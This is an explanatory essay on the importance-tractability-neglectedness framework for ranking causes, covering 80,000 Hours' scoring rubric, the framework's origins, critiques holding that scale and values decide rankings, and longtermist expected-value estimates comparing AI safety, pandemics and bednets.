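# Does scale decide importance-tractability-neglectedness rankings?

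## How causes are scored on scale, tractability and neglectedness

People who want their money or careers to do as much good as possible must first choose between problems that often have little in common, such as malaria and the risks from advanced AI. A donor considering malaria has something like a price to go on, because GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, has found health charities in poor countries that can save a child's life for about $3,000. No one can give a similar price for AI. Around 1,000 people work on keeping AI systems aligned with human aims and under human control, but no trial has measured how much one more would lower the chance of disaster. The $3,000 and 1,000-person figures come from *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter in the career guide of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find work with a large social impact.

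Two causes can be compared directly when both have a track record. Health economists, for example, count how many quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a treatment buys per dollar. One QALY is a year of life in full health, so a treatment gets credit both for adding years and for making sick years less bad. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes the difficulty of applying this approach to political advocacy, original research, and any field whose interventions nobody has studied well. Work on AI risk involves all three. The alternative is to make broader estimates of how big each problem is, how much of it extra effort would solve, and how much effort it already gets. Multiplying the three estimates gives a ranking. This method is usually called the ITN framework, for importance, tractability and neglectedness, although many writers now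 say "scale" for importance, and 80,000 Hours says "solvability" for tractability.

### The three factors as ratios

Donors and job-seekers want to know a cause's cost-effectiveness, the good done per extra dollar or worker. The framework splits this into three factors that people can estimate separately. Scale is how much better the world would be if somebody solved the whole problem. Tractability is the expected fraction of the problem solved by doubling the resources spent on it. Neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources from one extra dollar or worker, so it is higher when the problem has fewer resources already.

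EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who use evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of helping others), writes the factors as ratios:

- scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Scale is the good done per % of the problem solved, tractability is the % of the problem solved per % increase in resources, and neglectedness is the % increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

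This is algebra, so people can only object to the estimates that go in or the shortcuts used to make them. One shortcut comes from defining tractability by the effect of doubling resources. Using that figure for a single dollar assumes that the first dollar does about as much as the average dollar in the doubling. If returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling solves about the same further fraction of the problem, the first dollar does roughly 1.4 times as much as the average. That error is too small to matter in a comparison made in factors of ten.

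A small problem shows why scale is multiplied by the other factors. *Want to do good?*, from 80,000 Hours, uses the example of a BBC appeal to unplug idle phone chargers. The physicist David MacKay calculated that if nobody in Britain ever left a charger plugged in again, the country would save at most 0.01% of its personal power use. A campaign that solved a tenth of that problem would achieve almost nothing, however cheap and well run it was. The same effort spent persuading people to insulate their homes could have had over 750 times the effect.

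### Why the scores add up

Estimates for different causes can lie very far apart. 80,000 Hours gives spending as an example: about $300 billion a year on global health, and under $100 million on trying to end factory farming. That is a ratio of more than 3,000 to one. (The factory farming figure has grown since, to about $400 million of philanthropic money a year in 80,000 Hours' latest guide, and the ratio is still in the hundreds.)

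Numbers like these are awkward to multiply and hard to take in, so 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale. Because log(ABC) = log A + log B + log C, a scorer can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. Two points represent a factor of ten, so one point is a factor of a little over three. The ratio of $300 billion to $100 million comes to about seven points of neglectedness. Zero has no special meaning on any of the scales. A cause with 0 points for tractability is still slightly tractable, and only the difference between two causes' totals matters.

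### The rubric

80,000 Hours published a table for each factor that converts estimates into points. The tables appear side by side below, with two of the scale table's four yardsticks and most of its illustrations.

| Points | Scale: healthy life saved each year | Scale: cut in extinction risk | Illustration of scale | Neglectedness: direct spending a year (full-time staff) | Tractability: share solved by doubling effort |
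|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | | 10% | End the risk of nuclear war and pandemics | | |
| 14 | 1 billion QALYs | 1% | End extreme poverty | | |
| 12 | 100 million | 0.1% | Cure cancer | $100,000 or less (1 or less) | |
| 10 | 10 million | 0.01% | | $1 million (10) | |
| 8 | 1 million | 0.001% | End land use restrictions in major US cities | $10 million (100) | 100% |
| 6 | 100,000 | 0.0001% | | $100 million (1,000) | 10% |
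| 4 | 10,000 | 0.00001% | Identify all risky asteroids | $1 billion (10,000) | 1% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.000001% | Turn 10,000 people vegan | $10 billion (100,000) | 0.1% |
| 0 | 100 | 0.0000001% | Save 3 lives | $100 billion (1 million) | 0.01% |

Scale runs from 0 to 16 points, covering eight orders of magnitude. Neglectedness runs from 0 to 12, covering six, and tractability from 0 to 8, covering four. Scale accounts for 16 of the 36 possible points, but real causes may differ much less on a factor than its range allows. For example, 80,000 Hours assumes that even an obscure problem attracts at least $1 million a year unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise, which caps most causes at 10 points for neglectedness.

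The table has an extinction column because 80,000 Hours scores scale from the standpoint of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The future could hold far more people than are alive today, so on this view the largest problems are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's potential, for instance because a much worse way of running the world becomes impossible to undo. The table treats the entries in each row as equally good, so a 1% cut in extinction risk counts as much as a billion QALYs a year. 80,000 Hours calls this exchange rate extremely uncertain. If a problem has effects in several columns, the scorer uses the column where the effect is largest. People with other values can use the same framework with a different definition of scale.

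For neglectedness, the scorer instead uses the column with the lowest score, because that is where most of the resources are. A field with $1 billion a year but only 1,000 full-time staff therefore gets 4 points. Only direct effort counts, meaning money and people deliberately aimed at the problem. Few institutes study how to prevent ageing, for instance, but much ordinary biomedical research helps by accident, and nobody can say how many dollars that help is worth. 80,000 Hours leaves this accidental help out of the neglectedness score and lowers the tractability score instead, because doubling the small direct effort will not solve much more if others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

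Tractability is usually the hardest of the three to score because it requires a forecast, while scale and neglectedness can mostly be measured. Past results give some guidance for established fields such as HIV or malaria treatment. Where researchers have yet to find a method, scorers rely on judgement, ideally from a survey of experts. They use expected values, so a 10% chance of solving the entire problem counts the same as a certain 10% reduction. Ageing scores highly on scale and neglectedness, since almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from it in some way and few people work on it directly, but many scientists think it very hard to solve, which lowers its tractability score.

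### Scoring an invented cause

Suppose a parasitic disease, marsh fever, causes the loss of a million years of healthy life worldwide every year. It scores 8 points for scale. Charities and governments spend $10 million a year fighting it and employ 100 people full time, so it scores another 8 for neglectedness. Specialists guess that spending another $10 million a year would prevent a tenth of the illness, so it scores 6 for tractability, for a total of 22.

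The total score can be converted into the benefit of extra workers or money. One more worker adds 1% to the staff. If doubling the effort solves 10% of the problem, 1% more effort solves about 0.1% of it, which on a scale of a million QALYs is 1,000 QALYs a year. The second $10 million buys 100,000 QALYs, or one for every $100. The result for an extra worker agrees with 80,000 Hours' conversion table, supplied as a sanity check, in which a total of 20 points means that an extra worker saves 100 QALYs a year and 24 points means 10,000.

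A second disease, lake fever, does ten times the harm of marsh fever (10 points) and already has $1 billion a year and 10,000 staff (4 points). Doubling those resources would again solve a tenth of the problem (6 points), so lake fever totals 20. Although it is the bigger problem, an extra worker does a tenth as much good there as on marsh fever, because the field is a hundred times as crowded. The ranking of the two diseases is still a close call by the standard of 80,000 Hours, which treats gaps of 3 points or less that way and has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the gap is at least 4. It is also wary of the largest gaps. Taken literally, its scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but it doubts that the real differences are that big.

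A third cause has the same budget, staff and tractability as marsh fever, but solving it would cut the risk of human extinction by 1%. It scores 14 points on scale, compared with 8 for marsh fever, which brings its total to 28 instead of 22. If doubling the effort solved only 0.01% of the problem instead of 10%, this cause would lose all 6 of its tractability points and still tie with marsh fever.

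The totals also depend on where the scorer draws the boundary of a problem. Narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. "Malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health, and health in Kenya will look more pressing than health in Costa Rica. Neither result is wrong, but comparing a narrow problem with a broad one can mislead, and someone could raise a favourite cause's score by redefining it. A worse mistake is to change the boundary partway through scoring. A scorer who counts the worldwide burden of marsh fever under scale but a single country's budget under neglectedness will get a total that doesn't correspond to any actual problem.

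### Where the framework came from

The three criteria predate the arithmetic for scoring them. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Holden Karnofsky (2013) described how a new branch of GiveWell would look for giving opportunities beyond the charities GiveWell already recommended. He had come to think that he should evaluate whole causes, because it was very hard to judge a single project without knowing the field around it and who else was funding it. For each cause, he planned to ask what the problem was, what interventions were possible and who else was working on it. He would then look for causes where philanthropists were unusually scarce relative to the problem's importance and tractability. He proposed no formula and expected the answers to involve judgement calls.

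The formula comes from a December 2014 article about research problems of unknown difficulty by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared spending a dollar on research now with spending it a year later. Let B be the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, and z the total invested in the problem so far. He assumed that an extra dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where k is a constant, so the more people have already spent, the less the next dollar adds. The expected benefit of the dollar is then kB/z. Cotton-Barratt noticed that B looked like scale, 1/z like neglectedness and k like tractability. He had not set out to reproduce the three-factor model that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours were using informally, and he took the coincidence as some evidence that the model was robust.

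Cotton-Barratt found that a similar formula holds when other funders are also at work, with annual spending replacing total spending to date, and he applied it to nuclear fusion. He put annual spending at $5 billion and the annual benefit of success at $1,000 billion. For tractability, he took a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times what it has so far, and divided 0.5 by the natural logarithm of 100 (about 4.6). The result was $22 of expected benefit per dollar. He offered this as a rough first estimate, but thought it was enough to suggest that the world might be underinvesting in fusion and that a more careful calculation would be worthwhile.

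80,000 Hours first published its framework article in April 2016 and published scores for particular problems the same year. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, risks from AI scored more than 6 points above health in the developing world, the lowest-rated area on the list, on 80,000 Hours' baseline assumptions, which means they were rated over a thousand times more promising.

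80,000 Hours adopted the definition of tractability given above in a 2017 revision. Before then, it had scored solvability qualitatively, so the score had no units to cancel. The revision replaced this score with the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve, which might be 10% to 100% where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow. It also limited neglectedness to resources that people had allocated in order to solve the problem, because counting accidental help had proved impractical.

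GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and is now Coefficient Giving. It still chooses causes by the same criteria, but the foundation reports in *Strategic Cause Selection* that over the past decade it has come to put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it has found difficult to assess over the medium term. Weighting suits Karnofsky's criteria better than it suits the formula, because the formula multiplies its factors to calculate good done per dollar, and giving one factor extra weight means the result no longer measures that.

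### How 80,000 Hours ranks problems now

80,000 Hours no longer publishes numerical scores for the problems on its list. Arden Koehler, who had the final say over the list as website director, explained on the EA Forum that the staff did not think the rough calculations behind the numbers were driving their views, and that the numbers made the work look more precise than it was. She added that the ITN framework still "substantially drives our views". If the calculations were not driving the staff's views, the old scores may have recorded conclusions that people had reached in some other way.

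80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles* describes the present procedure, in which one person gathers opinions from inside and outside the organisation and works out an institutional position without a formula for combining them. Koehler says that when she held that role, she surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, started from the previous list, and moved problems up or down in response to feedback and events. She expected her own views to have an outsized influence. Most of the outside advisers share the organisation's basic worldview, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it would probably struggle to find out if this worldview were deeply mistaken.

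80,000 Hours merged its separate categories of problem into something closer to a single ranking in June 2025, as its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains. AI risk has been at or near the top since 2016. The main list now starts with AI systems that seek power against human interests, followed by extreme concentrations of power and engineered pandemics. Factory farming, global health and climate change rank lower. In April 2025 the organisation decided to focus on the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence, and it has since stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to AI, so the rankings of malaria and factory farming rest mostly on past research.

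The rubric is still online, with a warning from 80,000 Hours that the article and its choice of yardsticks are "not fully up-to-date" with its latest thinking, though it stands by the broad ideas. 80,000 Hours also says that the order of the current list is almost certainly wrong in places, and that assessments of tractability, and especially of scale, depend on a person's values and worldview.

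## The view that scale decides the ranking and values decide scale

A sceptic can push 80,000 Hours' admission about values much further. If scale outweighs the other two factors, then anyone who has settled how much future people and animals matter has already settled most of the ranking, and estimates of what extra effort could achieve hardly change it. Different critics have supplied different parts of this argument. At its strongest, it runs as follows:

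1. Causes lie much further apart on scale than on tractability or neglectedness.
2. When people multiply several numbers, the number that varies most largely fixes the order of the results.
3. So a ranking that multiplies the three factors is largely a ranking by scale.
4. Estimates of scale for very different causes rest largely on value assumptions, which are judgements about what matters and how much that evidence about the world does not settle.
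5. So the ranking largely reports the values of the people who made it.

If this view is right, someone who sees AI risk at the top of a list can infer that the list's makers care about the long-term future and believe AI could ruin it, but can infer very little about whether extra money or workers would make AI safer.

The argument starts from how widely causes differ on each factor, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Causes probably do differ more in scale than in tractability, which on one argument seldom varies more than a hundredfold between causes worth considering. It is less clear that they differ more in scale than in neglectedness. 80,000 Hours estimates that annual spending ranges from about $1 million on obscure problems to $300 billion on global health, so causes can differ in neglectedness by more than five orders of magnitude.

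The claim about multiplication is arithmetic, but scale settles the order of two causes only when the gap in scale exceeds the smaller cause's combined lead on the other two factors. For example, a cause that trails by 6 points on scale and leads by 2 on each of the other factors still ranks lower. A list shows scale dominance when most pairs of causes on it meet this condition, so that differences in scale alone largely fix its order. A wide spread in scale doesn't guarantee this, because bigger problems may attract bigger budgets. If every tenfold increase in scale brought a tenfold increase in spending, the loss in neglectedness would cancel the gain in scale, and tractability would decide the ranking.

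### Three claims that can come apart

It is easy to run together three claims here:

- The scoring range favours scale.
- Actual rankings follow scale.
- Scale follows values.

Each of these claims could be true without the next. Scale has the longest scoring range, at 16 of the 36 points, but a longer range carries no extra weight in itself because a point means the same thing for every factor. 80,000 Hours could extend the scale table to 30 points and every cause would keep its total. Each factor's influence depends on where real causes fall within its range. If they filled all three ranges evenly, with no relation between one score and another, scale would account for about 55% of the variance in the totals, neglectedness for 31% and tractability for 14%. (Variance goes with the square of the range, so these are the shares of 16², 12² and 8² in their sum.) Scale would then be the biggest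 influence on the ranking, but the other two factors could still often lift a smaller-scale cause above a larger one.

A donor choosing among causes with similar budgets and prospects will rank them by scale whatever the table's scoring ranges are. But the same table can also rank a bigger problem below a smaller one, as it did when lake fever scored 2 points lower than marsh fever because its field was more crowded.

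A ranking by scale doesn't have to depend on values, either. According to the figures 80,000 Hours uses, cancer causes 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, which makes cancer about three times as big a problem. Most people could accept that comparison without agreeing on the worth of animals or future generations. Values can also decide scale without deciding the ranking. Someone who cares about wild animals may think their suffering is a much larger problem than factory farming, but effective altruists give work on wild animal suffering much less support, partly because it seems much less tractable.

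### AI risk against factory farming

In the best-documented case of scale settling a comparison, an EA Forum user called OmariZi asked why 80,000 Hours ranked some problems above others with similar ratings. It described AI as very large in impact, somewhat neglected and moderately tractable. Factory farming was large in impact, moderately neglected and moderately tractable. Nuclear security was also large in impact, but not very neglected and only somewhat to moderately tractable. By these descriptions, factory farming matched or beat nuclear security on every factor, yet 80,000 Hours ranked nuclear security as the second-highest priority and factory farming lower. OmariZi guessed that the ranking reflected a judgement about long-term value.

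Someone at 80,000 Hours, whom OmariZi thanked as Ben, answered that the ranking was partly an overall judgement call and pointed to the estimates behind the words. The last column below converts his estimates to points using the rubric.

| Factor | AI risk | Factory farming | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About a 10% chance of a severe, even existential catastrophe within 100 years | Ending it would raise the expected value of the future by 0.01% to 0.1% | AI ahead by 4 to 6 points |
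| Neglectedness | About $100 million a year | $10 million to $100 million a year | Factory farming ahead by 0 to 2 points |
| Tractability | Doubling effort would cut the most serious risks by about 1% | Moderately tractable, with no percentage | None, if "moderately" means the same for both |

Ben concluded that 80,000 Hours rated the two causes similarly for neglectedness and tractability but thought the scale of AI was 100 to 1,000 times larger. He attributed the difference mainly to AI's potential to contribute to existential risk or have other very long-term effects. So OmariZi had guessed correctly, at least about AI. Ben did not discuss nuclear security, where the verbal ratings had pointed the wrong way.

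On these figures AI leads factory farming by 2 to 6 points overall. If the lead is 2 points, the ranking is a close call by 80,000 Hours' own standard, and factory farming would draw level if doubling the effort solved 10% of the problem. If the lead is 6 points, no estimate of tractability could change the ranking, because factory farming would gain only 4 points even if doubling the effort solved the whole problem.

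This is an example of scale deciding the ranking, though for only one pair of causes. The exchange is weaker evidence that values decided the scale scores. Ben's choice to measure both problems by their effect on the whole future is a value assumption, and by that measure the suffering of animals now on farms counts for very little. But the 10% chance of catastrophe is a forecast, and a longtermist who put it at 0.01% would score AI no higher on scale than factory farming. The ratio of 100 to 1,000 also depends on counting every "severe, even existential" catastrophe as the loss of the entire future. Someone with the same values who expected humanity to recover from most of these catastrophes would get a smaller ratio.

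### The exchange rates inside scale

80,000 Hours writes in its rubric that "the top rows will dominate the overall assessment of scale". This describes how to score scale, not how much scale affects the ranking. A problem's largest effect far outweighs its smaller ones. If solving a problem would cut extinction risk by 1% and also save a million QALYs a year, the first effect scores 14 points and the second 8, so the health benefit adds a thousandth to the total and the scorer can ignore it.

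The remark that the trade-offs between yardsticks are "very sensitive to big worldview and value judgements" casts more doubt on the ranking's neutrality. People disagree about what makes a life go well and about how to value future people and animals. Some doubt that economic growth is good at all, because it may worsen climate change or bring dangerous technologies sooner. Assigning points in the table still requires taking a position. The table gives 10 points both to $1 trillion a year of extra world output and to $30 billion a year of extra income for the poorest 2 billion people, so a dollar for the poorest counts as much as about $33 of general output. That ratio reflects both evidence about how much more a dollar helps a poor person and a view about whose gains matter.

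Changing an exchange rate changes the score of every cause that depends on it. Suppose someone thinks the table overvalues extinction risk a thousandfold relative to QALYs. AI then loses 6 points relative to health in poor countries, which is most of its lead in the 2016 scores that Effective Altruism Concepts reports. Its position relative to engineered pandemics need not change, because extinction risk accounts for most of the scale of both. The view that values decide the ranking is therefore much stronger for comparisons of AI with malaria than with other threats to humanity's survival.

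Rohan Selva-Radov (2023) writes in *The Ethics of Effectiveness* that neglectedness and tractability concern whether solutions are available and whether they work, whereas the importance of a cause is "determined by the value we place upon it". One of his examples is death. Epicurus held that being dead cannot harm anyone, since the dead have no experiences. A donor who agreed would count the illness that malaria causes but not the deaths, and would therefore consider malaria a much smaller problem.

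Selva-Radov's other main example is the size of the future. He cites an estimate of 100 trillion potential human lives, which means that lowering extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points saves 10 billion lives in expectation. If only people alive today count, the same reduction saves about 800,000. This one value assumption changes the scale of the problem by a factor of roughly 12,000, or 8 points, which is as much as the entire range for tractability. By the time he published the essay, Selva-Radov had come to doubt that trying to improve one's moral intuitions was worthwhile, but he did not retract the claim that rankings depend on them.

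His distinction between valuing problems and solving them isn't perfectly sharp, because estimating what share of a problem extra effort solves requires weighing the parts of the problem against each other. If a campaign gets hens out of cages and does nothing for farmed fish, the share of factory farming it solves depends on how much a fish counts relative to a hen.

Values also affect neglectedness, since 80,000 Hours points out that a problem can go neglected because other people don't value solving it. It cites an argument that someone who cares about a problem X times more than the average person should expect X times the impact, by their own lights, from working on it. 80,000 Hours thinks society dramatically undervalues the interests of future generations. If so, a longtermist will tend to find that the problems with the largest scale are also short of money, and for the same reason.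 This supports the sceptic, because neglectedness will then often push the ranking in the same direction as values already do through scale.

### Values behind words and numbers

A ranking that rests on values need not mislead readers if they can see what the values are. In *The marketing gap and a plea for moral inclusivity*, Michael Plant (2017) argued that effective altruist organisations should say which problems matter most on a range of moral outlooks, without endorsing any of those outlooks. He thought 80,000 Hours' choice of causes made sense only for people who want to maximise happiness over the whole of history, and not for people who want to make existing people happy but see no value in creating happy people. A quiz from 80,000 Hours, which Effective Altruism Concepts describes, gave readers some help by letting them vary the assumptions behind the 2016 scores.

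Short verbal ratings make value assumptions harder to spot. *Should you still use the ITN framework?*, an entry in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism, gives an example in which AI risk is rated high on importance and medium on neglectedness and tractability, while wild animal welfare is rated high on neglectedness and medium on importance and tractability. According to the essay, rational people choose different causes because their values and resources differ, but a reader of these ratings might think the choice is a matter of taste, with some people preferring importance and others neglectedness.

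Its remedy is the Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that breaks an unknown quantity into parts people can guess. A Fermi estimate might give the number of years of animal suffering a $1,000 donation prevents, or the amount by which a career in AI safety lowers the chance of extinction. Readers can then see that they are comparing two different goods. This complaint is about presentation, so an author can answer it by multiplying the three factors and stating the units, even if scale still decides the result.

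Rachel Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* comes closer to the full charge. Sadoff, then a Harvard student, noted that AI scored best on scale (15 out of 16) and worst on solvability (4 out of 8), and called on 80,000 Hours to stop treating it as a primary cause. Doubling the funding would reduce the risk by only 1%, which she considered negligible. But that reduction is large in the framework's terms, because 15 points of scale correspond to about 3 billion QALYs a year, and 1% of that is 30 million. This correction still partly supports the sceptic, since it shows that a problem can rank near the top because of its scale even when doubling the effort barely reduces it.

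However, Sadoff objects mainly to the evidence. She complains that 80,000 Hours neither cited nor explained its figure of up to 10% for the chance of a serious catastrophe, and that speculative threats benefit from the weaknesses of this kind of model. If she is right, the ranking largely reflects guesses about the future rather than values, and better evidence could in principle correct those guesses.

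Replacing words with numbers can make an existing opinion look like a result, which gives it more authority. Someone who already believes that AI is the most pressing problem may unintentionally choose inputs that produce the total they expected. One name for this is conclusion-laundering. The risk is greatest for broad or speculative problems, where few facts constrain the inputs, and much smaller in a comparison of malaria with diabetes. The opinion can just as easily concern facts as values, and it can enter through any of the three factors. An optimist about AI safety research, for instance, could bias the total through tractability alone.

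80,000 Hours' reason for dropping its scores fits this worry. But dropping them also weakens the sceptic's argument that multiplication explains the ranking, because people who order a list by judgement can give scale less weight than the formula would. Arden Koehler says that the value of reducing existential risk does not allow anyone to ignore all other considerations. The sceptic's claim about values is less affected by the change. Koehler also says that 80,000 Hours tends to see a problem's capacity to affect the long-run future as a key way it can be extremely pressing, and without a formula, outsiders can't check how much of the order comes from that belief.

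## The view that scale should decide the ranking

Defenders of scale can accept most of the sceptic's description but deny that it describes a fault. Suppose two problems get the same resources. One is a million times bigger, but doubling the resources would solve a hundred times as large a share of the smaller one. An extra dollar would still do 10,000 times as much good on the bigger problem. Rating each factor from one to five would hide that difference, and a donor who trusted the ratings could waste nearly everything they gave. On this view, scale should decide the ranking whenever problems differ that much in what is at stake and much less in the share that extra resources would solve.

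People may also need special help with scale, because they have poor intuitions about large numbers. Scope neglect is the tendency to care roughly as much about a few victims as about many. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* describes the best-known study, in which people were willing to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000. To correct for this, it proposes estimating how many people a problem affects, how badly and for how long, even if the numbers are rough.

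Scope neglect is a good reason to write numbers down, but intuition is no better at judging tractability than scale. When 80,000 Hours asked hundreds of people to guess which social programmes work, they did hardly better than chance. One American programme, Scared Straight, showed young offenders what life in jail was like and probably made them commit more crimes. The Washington State Institute for Public Policy estimated that each dollar spent on it caused more than $200 of social harm. So people who cite human bias as a reason to give scale the most influence must also claim that problems differ more in scale than in the other factors.

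### From poverty in rich countries to future generations

80,000 Hours changed its priorities several times over 15 years, as its co-founder Benjamin Todd describes in the organisation's 2026 career guide and in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. Each time, it moved to a problem that looked bigger than the last, but scale influenced each decision to a different degree.

The first move was from poverty in rich countries to global health. About 40 million Americans live in relative poverty, while 800 million people worldwide live in extreme poverty and are about 20 times poorer than someone on the US poverty line. Neglectedness also favored global health, since the United States spends $1.7 trillion a year on welfare and all countries together spend under $200 billion on overseas aid. That is about $42,500 for each American in poverty and $250 for each person in extreme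 poverty worldwide.

80,000 Hours' main figure is that work on the best global health programmes does about 100 times as much good as typical work on social problems in a rich country. It starts with a factor of 20, because a dollar does roughly 20 times as much good for someone 20 times poorer, and multiplies by five for choosing the best health programmes over average ones. Both factors are direct estimates of what money achieves, and the calculation uses neither the headcounts nor the budgets. If the donor would also have picked the best programme at home, the advantage shrinks to about 20.

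Factory farming came next, where around a trillion animals die each year. The guide calls the comparison with human illness philosophically controversial and gives no figure for weighing one against the other. Neglectedness was easier to measure, and the field gets about a thousandth as much funding as global health. Tractability also mattered. Persuading people to give up meat looked unpromising, because the share of Americans who are vegetarian has barely changed in two decades. But one campaign for cage-free eggs cost about $85 million over ten years and has kept around 1 billion hens out of cramped cages, or about 12 hens per dollar.

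Scale was the main reason for the move to future generations. If a generation lasts a century and humanity survives another 100 million years, a million generations are still to come, and a problem that affects them all could affect millions of times as many people as one confined to the present. The guide compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second war is about 1% worse if we count only people alive today, but vastly worse if we also count everyone who would have lived later. The guide adds that future people are neglected because they can't vote or buy things.

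The guide ranks engineered pandemics above climate change among threats to future generations. One reason is a forecast about scale, that climate change is unlikely to end civilisation. The other reasons concern neglectedness and tractability. Climate projects receive about $1.6 trillion a year from all sources, while work to prevent the worst pandemics probably receives less than $10 billion. The guide also describes pandemics as unusually solvable, since governments could look for new germs in waste water and stockpile protective equipment.

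80,000 Hours estimates that work on AI risk is plausibly another 100 times as effective as the best work on global health. AI risk gets less than 1% as much investment as global health, which alone would produce a factor of 100 if the two problems were equally big and returns were logarithmic. Todd thinks AI risk is much bigger but less tractable, and he settled on 100 after weighing these considerations against some general reasons to doubt very large differences. The estimate shows no factor comparable to the millionfold gap in scale that led the organisation to focus on future generations.

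### How many people the future could hold

The argument from the size of the future is older than 80,000 Hours. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom assumed that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ human minds at a time, so a century's delay would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives. For readers who doubt that a computer could have a mind, he also made the estimate with 10 billion biological humans around each star, and still found a loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

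Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although these numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny share of the total that extinction would waste. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion years. He therefore told utilitarians to concentrate on minimising existential risk. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gave totals for the whole future. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) reports that, on his figures, a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each, or 10⁵² similar lives as simulations.

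Bostrom said his conclusion assumes that the good in different people's lives adds up and that it doesn't count for much less because it comes later. He also considered people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. By their standards, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people alive when he wrote, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. Reducing existential risk would then be very important but wouldn't outweigh everything else, unless those people had some chance of surviving long enough to enjoy the settlement of space.

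The argument from the size of the future seems to assume that value adds up. Average utilitarianism, which judges a world by the average welfare of everyone in it, rejects that assumption. On this view, raising 10 billion people from a welfare of 1 to 2 beats adding any number of new people at 1.5, because the additions can never lift the average as far as 1.5, and this seems to remove most of the argument's force. But Tarsney and Thomas proved that the average view starts to behave like an additive one if the world also contains a large enough population that the choice doesn't affect, such as all the people and animals of the past. Each new life then counts for roughly the amount by which its welfare exceeds the average of that background population. They argue that the real background population may be large enough for this to matter, so the argument depends less on simple addition than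 it first appears to.

People who agree about the size and value of the future can still disagree about priorities. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) takes the same long view as Bostrom but rejects his rule that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority, arguing that people can substantially influence the long-term future in other ways.

### An expected-value calculation

Strong longtermism is the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. To test it, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, factored the size of the future into a cost-effectiveness comparison. They asked whether any way of spending $100 on the far future does more good than spending it on malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

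Greaves and MacAskill used three estimates of how many beings the future will contain in expectation. The most cautious, 10¹⁴, is based on humanity staying on Earth and lasting a million years, a plausible span for a mammal species, with 10 billion lives a century. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. The middle estimate, 10¹⁸, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance that humans settle the solar system. The main estimate is 10²⁴, which they regard as the least anyone could reasonably expect after giving some probability to wider space settlement and to conscious computers.

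Expectations of this kind depend mostly on the possibilities with the largest populations. A 50% chance that nobody will live after us only halves the expected number of future beings, but a 1% chance of a trillion beings a century for 100 million years raises the most cautious estimate a hundredfold.

Their calculation for AI safety goes as follows:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century is 0.1%. Surveys of experts tended to give 1% to 10%, so they consider this conservative.
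2. Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent 1% of those catastrophes, which lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000.
3. A donation of $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, so it lowers the risk by one in a trillion.
4. With 10¹⁴ future beings at stake, that is worth 100 lives.

The same method gives these results for other causes:

| Expected future beings | AI safety: lives per $100 | Pandemics: lives per $100 | Detecting remaining large asteroids: lives per $100 | Bednets: lives per $100 |
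|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 | 0.025 |

On the most cautious estimate, bednets beat asteroid detection easily and pandemic work narrowly. A very large future therefore isn't enough by itself to put every existential risk above bednets, though AI safety still beats them by a factor of 4,000.

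The factor that decides the ranking varies between pairs of existential risks. AI safety does about 5,000 times as much good per dollar as pandemic work, but the assumed chance of catastrophe is only about 22 times higher for AI. The rest of the gap comes from the cost of preventing 1% of the problem, which is $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics, so tractability and neglectedness together matter more than scale here. The pandemic figure is the cost of improving healthcare systems in general, at the top of the expected range, so part of AI's advantage may come from comparing a targeted programme with a very broad one. Scale does decide between AI and asteroids, because the risk from AI is forecast to be about 15 million times as large.

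Tractability hardly affects the comparison between AI safety and bednets on the larger estimates of how many future beings there will be. With 10²⁴ future beings, $1 billion spent on AI safety could prevent 40 trillion times less risk than Greaves and MacAskill suppose and still do as much expected good as bednets. They similarly argue that an objection from intractability would have to show that nothing society can do has more than a negligible effect on the far future's expected value, and that further research would almost certainly not find anything that does.

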